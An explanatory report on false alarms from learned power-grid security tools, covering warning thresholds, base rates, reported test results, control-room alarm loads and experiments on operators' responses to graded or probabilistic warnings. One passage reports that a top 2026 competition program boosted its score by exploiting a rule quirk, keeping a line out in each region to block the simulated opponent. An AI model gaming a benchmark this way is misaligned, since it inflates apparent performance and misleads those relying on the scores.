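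p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold falls quickly as misses become more serious:

| A miss costs | Warn when the probability of insecurity exceeds |
|---|---|
| As much as a false alarm | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 9% |
| 100 times as much | 1% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |

A missed insecure case does harm only if the contingency happens, so C_miss should be the cost of the outage multiplied by the probability of the contingency. Without that weighting, the warning threshold would be very low, because a blackout may cost many thousands of times as much as a needless redispatch. Cremer and Strbac build the weighting into their rule. In one of their tests, an outage costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm and the contingency has a probability of 0.0002. The expected cost of a miss is then about twice that of a false alarm, so the tool should warn when the estimated probability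 of insecurity is above 33%. If a storm made the contingency ten times as likely, the threshold would drop to about 5%, and the model would not need retraining.

Under this rule, a well-calibrated tool with a 1% threshold will warn about a case with a 2% chance of being insecure, and 98 out of 100 such warnings will be false. Each is still worth sending if the operator responds to it. But the rule weighs the consequences of each false alarm separately, so it leaves out the cry-wolf effect, the possibility that repeated false alarms make the operator slower to act on a true one.

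The tool's probabilities also need to be right for the grid as it runs, but training data usually contain far too many insecure cases. Cremer and Strbac tested calibration on a contingency for which about 48% of cases were insecure. If only 0.1% were insecure in real operation, every probability the tool gave would imply odds about 900 times too high. Of the cases it rated 90% likely to be insecure, only about 1% would be. This assumes that insecure cases look the same in the data and in operation, and that secure cases do too. Engineers can correct the probabilities with simple arithmetic, but only if they know the real base rate.

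Cremer and Strbac found that risk was high when they applied the cost-based threshold to AdaBoost's raw scores without calibrating them, particularly where misses cost far more than false alarms.

### Few errors in the test, many in the control room

In an early demonstration, Cremer and Strbac trained a simple decision tree on 3,500 cases for one contingency on the six-bus grid and tested it on 1,500 others, of which 11% were insecure. The tree was wrong in only 0.9% of the test cases. It gave false alarms in 0.3% of the secure cases but missed 5.4% of the insecure ones, presumably because far fewer of the training cases were insecure.

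At those rates, about 97% of the tree's warnings in the test were true. If only one case in 1,000 were insecure, about 24% of its warnings would be true. Based on the experiments on alarms, people would nearly always heed the warnings at 97% and might start to ignore them at 24%.

A probability can also help show which answers to check. For another contingency, the calibrated AdaBoost model got 20 of 1,500 test cases wrong. Cremer and Strbac ranked all 1,500 by the expected cost of relying on the model's answer, checked them in that order with a conventional calculation, and found all 20 errors after 59 checks. When they used an ordinary classifier and checked the cases it labelled secure, they needed 1,205 checks to find all the misses.

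The researchers knew that 59 checks were enough only because they already had the right answers. An engineer in a control room could not tell whether they had found the last error, and would have to stop when time ran out.

The French grid was also harder. Cremer and Strbac tested 11 contingencies under 1,500 operating conditions each, and the models got 1,093 of the 16,500 cases wrong, or about 7%. Finding half of those errors took 2,215 simulations. At 57 seconds each, running them one after another would take about 35 hours, so a control room would need to run many in parallel.

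### Error rates in 2026

Cremer's group has since published a successor, *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* (Arowolo, Yang and Cremer, 2026), which simulated 22 faults on a 68-bus test grid, this time following the disturbance for ten seconds. The model had already trained on 100 million artificial data sets and needs no further training for the grid. It predicts by comparing each new case with labelled examples.

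The paper reports how many insecure cases the model caught and the average of its success rates on secure and insecure cases. The false alarm rates below follow from those two figures. The last column applies the base rate of one in 1,000 to each result.

| Test | Hit rate | False alarm rate | PPV if 0.1% of cases are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cremer and Strbac, decision tree, one contingency | 94.6% | 0.3% | 24% |
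| Arowolo and colleagues, each fault separately, 12,000 examples | 96.4% | about 1% | 9% |
| Same model, all 22 faults together | 90.1% | about 3% | 3% |
| Same model, a new fault, 10 examples | 83.6% | about 9% | 0.9% |
| Same model, a fault at a new location, 10 examples | 78.2% | about 18% | 0.4% |

The comparison with 2019 is a poor measure of progress, since the 68-bus grid and its faults are much harder problems. The bottom two rows are more worrying because the model does noticeably worse on a fault that is missing from its examples, and worse again if it has no examples of any fault at that location. Arowolo and colleagues gave it ten labelled cases of the new fault to help it adjust. They say its ability to handle completely new locations is limited, and advise operators to validate its output before making a decision.

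Even the better rows may overstate how well these models would perform on a real grid. On average, about 44% of the simulated cases were insecure, but the share varied widely from fault to fault. For the fault with the lowest share, only 1% of cases were insecure. The model that handled all 22 faults together caught 59% of those cases, and an older method caught 3%. A model trained to reduce its total error can do very well on such data by calling nearly every case secure. Lowering the warning threshold would probably catch some of the missed cases but also cause more false alarms.

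Errors can also cluster just after a fault. *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026) tested learned detectors that would disconnect equipment without asking an operator. One tripped falsely in 0.006% of the short stretches of data from well before a fault and in 0.138% of those from just after a fault had cleared, about 23 times as often. All the others also tripped falsely more often after a fault. If advisory tools behave similarly, an average false alarm rate will understate how often operators get false warnings when they are busiest.

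### Grids and layouts the tool has never seen

A transmission grid changes its layout all the time as lines go in and out of service. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,785 different layouts among 4,393 recorded network states in seven months of data from ELES, which runs Slovenia's transmission grid. Of these layouts, 1,049 occurred only once, and the rest typically came and went within about three hours.

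Their tool therefore estimates how long a short circuit the grid could survive by looking up only past cases with exactly the same lines in service. If it finds none, it gives no estimate and refers the case for full simulation. It also refers cases in which the estimated time is too short.

This caution leads to many unnecessary simulations. When Cerar and colleagues counted a state as unsafe if it couldn't survive a short circuit of 150 milliseconds, the tool caught 92.5% of the unsafe states but sent 51% of all states for simulation, including about 44% of the safe ones. Most of the unnecessary simulations were probably due to missing examples rather than wrong estimates. When states only had to survive a short circuit of 100 milliseconds, none were unsafe, but the tool still sent 40% of them for simulation.

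For those figures, the tool could look up later cases as well as earlier ones. In live use, only 59% of states had an earlier match, even with constant updating. If engineers had stopped adding cases at some point, at most 3% of later states would have had a match. A tool that performed well in a trial last winter could therefore have almost no relevant cases this summer if no one had updated it.

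A new layout is not necessarily dangerous. Cerar and colleagues treated two layouts as different if a single line differed, and all the lines that varied were in neighbouring countries' grids. They also compared their tool with an ordinary trained model that always gives an answer. When both referred the same number of cases, the two caught nearly the same share of unsafe states (about 96% to 97%). The benefit of abstaining is that an operator can tell "this looks unsafe" from "there is nothing to compare this with", but the study didn't test whether operators would find that useful.

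Cerar and colleagues tried seven indicators of when a tool is likely to be wrong, such as how closely the past cases agreed with one another. The distance to the most similar past case worked best on the Slovenian data, but on a simulated 39-bus grid it was slightly worse than no indicator. A measure of confidence that works on one grid therefore needs testing again on another.

A tool that works on one grid can fail on another. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks*, trained a stability classifier on two test grids, where it classified about 92% of new cases correctly. On a third grid, for which it had no stability training, its accuracy fell to 68%. It still caught all or nearly all of the unstable cases there, but only because it called almost everything unstable, so the hit rate alone would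 hide the failure.

Huang and colleagues also fixed the warning threshold at 50%, which fits the cost-based rule only if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. A different threshold might not have helped much, though, because the classifier apparently couldn't distinguish stable cases from unstable ones on the new grid.

Smaller changes to the layout had little effect on the average error but caused some very large errors. Another part of the system estimates voltage angles, which determine how power flows through the network. When Huang and colleagues opened one or two lines at random on a 25,000-bus grid, the average error stayed at 0.0038 degrees, but the largest error rose from 0.07 degrees to 28. It occurred in the one or two cases out of 56 where the open line had left a few buses only weakly connected to the rest. Operators are most likely to need help in unusual situations like these,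 and they can't judge from a low average error how the tool will perform there.

### A competition that rationed alarms

The classifiers above treat each case separately, so a warning at noon doesn't affect whether they warn again at 12:05. A 2021 competition instead limited how many alarms a program could raise. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how about 100 participants entered programs that ran a simulated grid by switching lines, rearranging substations and redispatching power stations. An "opponent" disconnected a line about once a day. The programs could also raise an alarm to an imaginary operator if they predicted a loss of control.

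Each alarm used 1 point from an "attention budget". The budget regained 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of 3, so a program could raise three alarms in quick succession and then had to wait. A program that started with a full budget could raise at most about 13 alarms in a week.

Alarms counted only if they came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, which meant that some customers lost power. With less warning, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and an earlier alarm would be too vague. The ideal was 35 minutes. The published scores fit this formula:

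Score = 100 × (1 − ((35 − minutes before failure) / 25)²) × area factor

The formula printed in the paper has no square. The area factor was 1 if the alarm named the correct part of the grid, out of three, and about two thirds if it didn't. A failure without a valid alarm took 200 points off the score. These alarm scores made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

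The two best programs each got through 16 of the 24 test weeks without a failure. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. The scores imply that only one of those nine alarms named the right area. The programs also raised alarms before the other seven failures, but six came just ten minutes ahead and one came 75 minutes ahead. Many of these failures followed soon after the opponent disconnected an important line, which no program could have predicted.

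A run without a failure received the full 100 points however many alarms the program had raised. Marot and colleagues reasonably wanted to reward programs for avoiding failures, but this meant the competition hardly measured false alarms. They report that the winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day. That comes to about 80 alarms over the roughly 130 days it kept the grid running. If only the five valid ones count as true, its PPV was about 6%, and the runner-up's was about 4%. These figures may be a little too low, since in some of the other cases the program could have been close to failing before it recovered.

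The budget is also a poor model of the cry-wolf effect. Marot and colleagues write that the relationship between operator and software should improve after a relevant warning and suffer after an irrelevant one. But in the competition, which involved no real operators, true and false alarms both used exactly 1 point, and the budget recovered at the same speed after either. The budget therefore represents an operator's limited time but not their loss of trust.

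Still, the limit forced the programs to be selective. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that the winning program searched for sequences of up to four actions that might fix an overload and raised an alarm if it couldn't resolve the problem. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and often ran short of its alarm budget. It also used a learned model to estimate how appropriate an alarm would be, with a threshold of 70%. Under the cost-based rule, a threshold that high would make sense only if a false alarm were more than twice as bad as a miss. A small budget makes this more reasonable, because a wasted alarm can leave none for a real emergency.

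Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules of their own on 24 month-long runs, all of which ended in failure. An alarm for any overload while a line was out worked before 14 of the failures when the program took no action on the grid, but before only 10 when a more capable program was in control. Adding an alarm for overloads that would follow the loss of another line, much as real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) does, raised the numbers to 21 and 13. A capable program fixes the obvious problems itself, so the remaining failures are harder to predict. Simple rules may therefore give less useful warnings to an operator supervising a good learned tool than to one supervising a bad tool.

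### Better control, but no more alarms

The competition series ran every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026). The 2023 competition still included alarms. Documentation by RTE (2023), the company that runs France's transmission grid, describes a score that combined operating cost, the use of renewable energy and an "alert" feature for assisting operators.

A 2026 challenge built on the same series stopped scoring warnings. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) explain that 80% of the score came from operating cost and 20% from the use of renewable energy. Their program was among the top five and completed 189 of 208 scenarios on a 118-bus grid, but warning anyone before the other 19 failed would not have raised its score. The program isn't a learned tool, because it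 chooses its actions by calculating and simulating their effects over the next ten minutes.

Part of its success came from a quirk in the rules. The simulated opponent could not start an attack in a region if one of the lines it was allowed to attack there was already out of service, so the program kept one such line switched off in each region whenever it could. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this, but a storm can hit a region where a line is already out, so the completion rate is a weaker guide to performance on a real grid than it seems.

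Programs in this line of work still use thresholds. *Learning to Run Power Networks* traces a "warning flag" back to a 2019 entry and says that all later solutions used it. The flag triggers the program to intervene when a line's loading passes a certain level, and it does not have to alert an operator.

If these programs come to control rooms as advisories, somebody will have to restore the alarms, and that may be harder by then because programs that fail less often give fewer occasions for a true alarm. The 2021 winner failed in a third of its scenarios and the 2026 program in about 9%, although the grids and rules were too different for a strict comparison. If a program failed half as often and its alarm module raised just as many false alarms, a PPV of 6% would fall to about 3%.

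## How many false alarms could a learned grid tool afford?

A learned tool can raise false alarms in only about 0.1% of safe cases if half of its warnings are to be correct, assuming the 95% hit rate and 0.1% base rate from the worked example. The better tools in recent tests had false alarm rates about ten times as high. A tool's false alarm rate could be much higher if a conventional simulation caught most of the false alarms before the operator saw them.

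### Working back from a target

Rearranging the PPV formula gives the highest false alarm rate, f, that a target PPV allows, where h is the hit rate and b is the base rate:

f = h × b × (1 − PPV) / (PPV × (1 − b))

For a target PPV of 0.5, the PPV terms cancel, and f is 0.95 × 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.095%. So if problems are rare and the tool catches most of them, its false alarm rate must be about as low as the base rate for half its warnings to be true.

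| Target PPV | Highest false alarm rate, base rate 0.1% | False warnings a year | Highest false alarm rate, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29% | 300 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.10% | 100 | 0.96% |
| 0.7 | 0.04% | 43 | 0.41% |

None of these targets is a proven limit. Participants in Getty and colleagues' experiment slowed down at a PPV of 0.25, while students in Manzey and colleagues' study answered nearly every alarm at a PPV of 0.7, even when they couldn't check them. The air traffic control centres that showed no cry-wolf effect had PPVs between 0.42 and 0.72, so 0.5 seems a reasonable target for professionals.

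Of the tools in the 2019 and 2026 tests, only the simple decision tree, with a false alarm rate of 0.3%, comes close to even the lowest target. Engineers could reduce false alarms by raising the warning threshold, but the tool would then miss more problems and need an even lower false alarm rate to reach the same PPV. With a hit rate of 60%, it would need a false alarm rate of no more than 0.06% to reach a PPV of 0.5.

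The allowance is also only as accurate as the estimate of the base rate. Suppose engineers believe that 1% of cases are insecure and accept a false alarm rate of 0.96%, expecting a PPV of 50%. If only 0.1% of cases are insecure, the PPV will be about 9%.

### Few warnings can still be too many to believe

As with alarm fatigue in hospitals, operators can find it hard to believe a grid tool's warnings when few are true, or hard to deal with them when there are too many. The share of false warnings and the total number of warnings need separate limits, because a tool can meet one limit and exceed the other.

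The tool in the worked example makes 144 assessments in a 12-hour shift, so a 1% false alarm rate gives one or two false warnings per shift. Checking them takes very little work, but only 9% of the tool's warnings are true.

A tool that assesses each of 9,000 contingencies separately could have the opposite problem. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it would give about 0.9 false warnings per run, or 130 per shift. If 0.1% of the contingencies are harmful, its PPV would be about 90%. But the operator would get about 1,360 warnings per shift, true and false, many of them probably repeats.

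Standards for chemical plants and similar industries give a rough idea of how many alarms one person can handle. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, summarises them. The target is about one alarm per operator every ten minutes, and an average of more than two in that time is poor. Ten minutes is roughly how long an operator needs to assess a problem, act on it and see the plant recover.

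Over a 12-hour shift, this comes to about 75 acceptable alarms and a maximum of about 150. The 130 false warnings would take up most of that maximum, leaving room for only about 20 true warnings and alarms from other programs.

Some grid control rooms have no spare capacity for false alarms. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) presents six months of alarms from one switching desk at FirstEnergy, the company at the centre of the 2003 blackout. The desk averaged 786 alarms a day, against a maximum of 300 in the standards, and even its quietest day had 170. (The six-month total implies about 1,500 a day, possibly because it includes messages that a condition has returned to normal.) The desk spent 26% of the time in an "alarm flood" (ten or more alarms in ten minutes), against a target of under 1% in the standards.

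Three more warnings a day would add little to that load, but operators might overlook them among the other alarms. FirstEnergy concluded that it was asking operators to decide which alarms to ignore when it should have been sending them only alarms that needed action.

The limits from chemical plants may not suit a power grid, and the IChemE Safety Centre tells other industries to adjust them. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering adds that what is acceptable over a short period depends more on the kind of alarm than on the number. A contingency warning that needs a ten-minute study fits the standards' assumption quite well, but one that leads to redispatch could keep an operator busy for much longer.

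### Why a 70% floor doesn't help

Some researchers have looked for the reliability below which a warning system does more harm than good. The best-known figure, 70%, comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) explain in *Separation Management* how Wickens and Dixon reached it, and repeat the analysis for the FAA with a different method.

Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, and fitted a line to the scores. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%).

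Rein and colleagues used the size of each effect instead of a score. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave this line:

Effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The effect is zero at a reliability of 65%. Diack and colleagues cite a 2013 version of the analysis for a figure of 67%.

The confidence interval in the 2012 analysis runs from 39% to 72%, so the floor could be almost anywhere in the relevant range. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid did harm, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossing point. Most participants were also novices. Rein and colleagues warn that experienced controllers already perform well, so even an aid with a reliability of 80% or 90% might make them worse. Bartlett and McCarley's *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* found that aids with reliabilities of 85% and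 96% improved performance, which is compatible with a floor anywhere in that interval.

An exact floor would still be of little use on a grid, because reliability here means overall accuracy:

Reliability = (hits + correct silences) / all cases

The tool in the worked example has a reliability of 99.0%, lower than the 99.9% that a tool that never warned would have. A tool with the example's hit rate that just reached the 70% reliability floor would give about 31,500 false warnings a year, or 86 a day, and roughly one warning in 300 would be true.

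The floor makes more sense when problems are common. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment with the gauge, half the trials had a problem. A tool that correctly classifies 70% of safe cases and 70% of unsafe cases has a PPV of 70% at that base rate, but 0.2% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Rein and colleagues had a similar problem with a program that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. They counted a case whenever two aircraft came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other. In Washington's airspace, the program's best reliability was 96%, but many of the cases in which it correctly gave no alert involved aircraft too far apart to concern a controller. When the researchers gave no credit for correctly withholding an alert, the best reliability was 19%. The program's best PPV, which doesn't depend on how many alerts it correctly withheld, was about 20%.

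PPV is therefore a better measure for rare events, but Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between PPV and the benefit of an aid, so they could not propose a minimum. In *Human operators' blind compliance, reliance, and dependence behaviors*, Schuler and Yang combined 68 data points from eight sources. They found that the rate at which people followed a warning without checking the raw data rose by about eight percentage points for every ten-point rise in PPV. Their straight-line model could not reveal a sudden drop in compliance, but if the relationship is gradual, there is no safe minimum PPV, and any reduction in false alarms should help somewhat.

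### The best threshold may be one that people ignore

Raising the warning threshold to remove false alarms conflicts with the cost-based rule, which calls for a low threshold when misses are expensive. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates the conflict with the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to the flock, so a response costs $60. A wolf would kill about three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings could then be false. But the villagers stopped coming when only about 67% of his warnings had been false.

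Roulston and Smith then let compliance depend on the threshold. In their simplest model, the two are equal, so people act on 30% of warnings if the threshold is 30%. All forecast probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common, and the forecasts are well calibrated. If responding costs almost nothing, a threshold t gives these results:

Share of losses that warnings cover = 1 − t²

Share of losses that people avoid = t × (1 − t²)

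| Warning threshold | Losses that warnings cover | Warnings that people act on | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 91% | 30% | 27% |
| 58% | 66% | 58% | 38% |
| 80% | 36% | 80% | 29% |

If people acted on every warning, the best threshold would be close to zero. Here it is about 58%, because a lower threshold loses more through ignored warnings than it gains by covering more events. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

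The simple model implies that the event happens half the time, so they also tried rarer events and different degrees of intolerance to false alarms. In one case, the loss was 100 times the cost of responding, which would normally call for a threshold of 1%. If confident forecasts were fairly common and people only mildly intolerant, a threshold of about 30% cut the expected cost by more than half. If events were rare and people very intolerant, the best threshold saved less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain warnings and there were hardly any of them.

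A power grid could easily be in that position. If operators are intolerant of false alarms and the tool is seldom certain, no threshold will work well, and engineers need to improve the tool or change what happens after it warns. But nobody knows how intolerant operators are, and Roulston and Smith say that the relationship between threshold and compliance is poorly understood in general. Their model also leaves out the option to check a warning, and having that option greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect in the laboratory.

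Some evidence favours low thresholds. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while a display warned of approaching aircraft. When the threshold was low enough to give four false alarms for every miss, the pilots complied less but did better at tracking. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that the extra false alarms were justified. However, more than half of the aircraft in that condition were real conflicts, so 72% of the warnings were true even at the low threshold. We can infer little from this result about a tool with a PPV of 9%.

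### Would people choose a tool with fewer false alarms?

People tend to underestimate how much false alarms cost when problems are rare. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) gave 207 people the chance to pay $5 for protection against losing $20 if a randomly drawn ball was black. Participants knew the chance of a black ball, which was between 10% and 50%, and could bid for a warning signal whose false alarm and miss rates they could work out.

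Suppose the chance of a black ball is 10%. Without a signal, the best choice is to go unprotected, which costs $2 on average. A perfect signal would reduce the average cost to 50 cents, so it is worth $1.50. If the signal also gives a false alarm for a third of the safe balls, needless protection costs 0.9 × 1/3 × $5, or $1.50, and the signal is worth nothing. If it misses a third of the black balls instead, it is still worth $1.

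So at a base rate of 10%, each percentage point of false alarms should lower a bid three times as much as a percentage point of misses. But participants' bids responded almost equally to the two kinds of error at every base rate. When black balls were rare (10% or 20%), people overpaid by about 61 cents on average for signals that gave false alarms but never missed. Ugarov and colleagues tested several explanations, including attitudes to risk, and concluded that many people don't distinguish between the two error rates.

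The same confusion affected how people used the signals. When a signal that could give false alarms but never missed indicated a safe ball, 28% of participants still paid for protection, compared with 5% when a perfect signal did. The ball was certain to be safe in both cases. This could partly explain why false alarms reduced reliance in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, even though the students knew their aid would never miss a failure.

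A utility that compares learned tools by their error rates could make a similar mistake. In the worked example, raising the false alarm rate by one percentage point adds 1,050 false warnings a year, while lowering the hit rate by one percentage point adds about one missed case. The missed case may still matter more, but the two changes are not equivalent. The experiment is only a rough guide to what a utility would choose, because its lowest base rate was a hundred times that of the worked example and its participants didn't use a signal for months.

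### Ways to ease the conflict

Probably the best way to ease the conflict is to have a conventional simulation check each of the learned tool's warnings automatically and show the operator only those it confirms. To raise the PPV in the worked example from 9% to 50%, the check would need to remove about 90% of the false alarms, and to reach 70%, about 96%. Both figures assume that the check keeps all the true warnings.

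The learned tool could then have a much lower threshold, because most false alarms would use only computing time. If it screens 9,000 contingencies with a 1% false alarm rate, it sends about 90 safe ones for simulation on every run. At 57 seconds each, the time Cremer and Strbac gave for the French grid, about 18 simulations would have to run in parallel to finish within five minutes. The check would delay true warnings a little, but less than an operator's own ten-minute study would.

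An automatic check, like an operator's own, can't catch mistakes that come from a wrong state estimate. It also can't catch misses, because it examines only the cases the tool flags. And by removing most false alarms, it makes operators more likely to become complacent.

Grouping repeated warnings mainly reduces workload. If 40 contingencies would all overload the same transformer, the operator needs one message about the transformer, with the contingencies listed underneath. A warning that stays true for an hour should appear once, not 12 times.

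Grouping can raise or lower the PPV. In the worked example, the 100 hits a year might form about nine episodes. If false warnings last 15 minutes each, the 1,050 false alarms form 350 episodes, and the PPV is about 2.5%. If they last two hours each, they form about 44 episodes, and the PPV is about 17%. Engineers therefore need to measure the PPV again after grouping.

Persistent false warnings are often worth tracing to their source. At FirstEnergy, a single device caused more than a tenth of the desk's alarms, and Bhatt and colleagues note that fixing a few such items can make a huge difference. The remedial action scheme missing from a model would be a similar case. Until engineers correct the model, operators could "shelve" the warning, which hides it for a limited time. It would then return, in case somebody has turned the scheme off.

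Graded warnings separate strong evidence from weak. Suppose the worked example's tool put 80 of its hits and 50 of its false alarms in an upper level. That level would have a PPV of 62%, while the lower level would have 20 hits among 1,020 warnings, a PPV of 2%. Operators would have good reason to respond to the upper level at once, but they might soon ignore the lower level and miss the fifth of the hits it contains.

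The lower level could go to an engineer instead. Bhatt and colleagues recommend a similar split for ordinary alarms. Alarms that need action would go in one window, information about the state of the system would go in another, and the rest would go directly to equipment staff. With an engineer handling the weaker warnings, the operator would not have to deal with them, but the engineer would need to be on duty and have time to look at them.

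Graded warnings alone may not help operators much. Wickens and Colcombe also tested a "maybe" level between a warning and silence, and found no overall advantage over a simple warning. In their first experiment, with 12 pilots, the extra level sped up responses when the tracking task was easy but slowed them when it was hard. If grid operators react the same way, graded warnings would be least useful during a storm.

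## Does showing a tool's confidence keep operators' trust?

Showing a tool's confidence can weaken the cry-wolf effect but doesn't remove it. In laboratory experiments, people made better decisions when a warning came with a probability or a likelihood level, but they still ignored many of the lower-confidence warnings, including true ones. The benefit depends on the stated confidence being roughly right, which is hard to ensure for a machine-learning tool when the grid keeps changing.

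### Four ways to show it

A plain warning hides the probability behind it. With a warning threshold of 33%, a case at 34% looks the same as one at 99%. Engineers could show the difference in several ways, here with invented messages:

| Display | What the operator might see |
|---|---|
| Likelihood alarm | Red for "overload if line 12 trips", amber for "possible overload if line 12 trips" |
| Probability | "If line 12 trips, 70% chance that transformer 4 overloads" |
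| Range | "If line 12 trips, transformer 4 will carry 96% to 112% of its limit" |
| Out-of-training notice | "The training data contain no similar layout" |

A likelihood alarm sorts warnings into levels by probability. A range shows how far off the estimate could be. A notice shows the operator when the model has no comparable cases, so any probability next to it may mean little.

Probabilities need careful wording. The 70% in the table applies only if line 12 trips, which it probably won't. An operator who overlooks that condition will see 20 such warnings pass without an event and conclude that the tool exaggerates.

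### Do graded warnings improve decisions?

Wickens and Colcombe found no overall advantage in a "maybe" level, but some other experiments have been more favourable. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) did the early work on likelihood alarms. Their participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal", and a simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. Sorkin and his colleagues concluded that such alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks and don't necessarily add to the mental load. The experiment had only four participants, so it was closer to a demonstration of the idea than a test of it.

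*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) describes a larger test. Three groups, 44 students in all, worked in the simulated chemical plant from Manzey's earlier experiments and had no way to check a warning. Each group got 68 warnings for 100 containers, and about 29 of the warnings were true. One group saw every warning in red. Another saw the 16 strongest in red (88% true) and the other 52 in yellow (29% true). The third group saw those 52 split into 18 amber warnings (50% true) and 34 yellow ones (18% true).

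| Warning levels | Warnings answered | True warnings answered (estimate) | False warnings answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 16 of 29 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 52 yellow | 17 of 29 | 11 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 16 of 16 red, 12 of 18 amber, 1 of 34 yellow | 20 of 29 | 9 |

(The estimates assume that students couldn't tell true warnings from false ones of the same colour.)

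Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed problems didn't fall detectably, although the estimates suggest a larger experiment might have found a small drop.

Decisions improved mainly because the students with graded warnings shifted their attention to the more reliable ones. All three groups answered a similar number of warnings in total. The cry-wolf effect moved to the lower level, and students with two levels ignored about 11 of the 15 true problems marked in yellow. Wiczorek and colleagues describe the same pattern in an earlier experiment, in which students answered 99% of red warnings and 31% of yellow ones, compared with about 70% when all warnings looked alike.

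The group with three levels treated yellow almost exactly like green. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suspect that a plain alarm with a higher threshold would have worked just as well, which seems quite likely. They cite a 2012 experiment in which a higher threshold made people comply more without making them miss more problems.

This supports sending a grid's weak warnings to an engineer. In the earlier example of graded warnings, only 2% of the lower-level warnings were true, far below the 18% for the warnings that students ignored. A lower level might still help an operator who has time to check warnings, because the levels would show which ones most need checking.

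### A probability or fewer false alarms?

Engineers with limited time might have to choose between reducing a tool's false alarms and showing its probabilities. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) compares the two remedies directly. The dissertation behind the article, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), gives the details.

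The analysis covered 354 students who played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost exceeded 20%. A decision aid advised most of the students whether to salt. The experimenters varied the threshold for this advice and also showed half of the advised students the probability of frost.

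| Aid advises salting above | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that was false | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

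(The costs are expected values, so they don't depend on luck with the weather.)

Adding the probability to the 20% advice saved students $59 a night and made them follow the advice more often. The best they could have done was to follow it every time, which would have cost $920. The $59 saving closed nearly half the gap between that figure and what they spent without the probability. Raising the threshold to 30% instead of adding the probability saved $17, which was not statistically significant, and didn't increase compliance.

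This was a weak test of reducing false alarms, though, because the higher threshold lowered the share of false advice only from 64% to 60%. An automatic check on a grid tool might cut the share of false warnings from 91% to 50%, which could have a much larger effect. Very frequent false alarms did do harm. With the 10% threshold, students who saw only the advice did no better than students with no advice. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers as calling false alarms "a subtle contributing factor" when people don't comply with weather warnings.

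Students said they trusted the forecasts most when the aid used the 40% threshold, yet that was when they followed its advice least. A survey that asks operators whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what they do after its warnings.

Showing a probability can also make decisions worse when the probability is low. In an earlier version of the salting task, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was above about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a forecast temperature. This problem could be worse for a grid tool. If a missed problem does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, a 2% chance justifies a warning, but operators who see "2%" may ignore it.

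LeClerc suggests comparing the forecast odds of a rare event with its usual odds. At a base rate of 0.1%, a display could replace "2%" with "about 20 times the usual risk". LeClerc also mentions evidence from medicine that such comparisons can make people too cautious, so a grid display should probably show both the probability and the comparison.

### Flat advice and exaggeration

People seem to judge a wrong recommendation more harshly when it came without a probability, because it sounded certain. Bolton and Katok (2018) studied this in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* with a cost-loss game. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. Protection cost 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others. The probability of the loss changed every round and averaged 50%.

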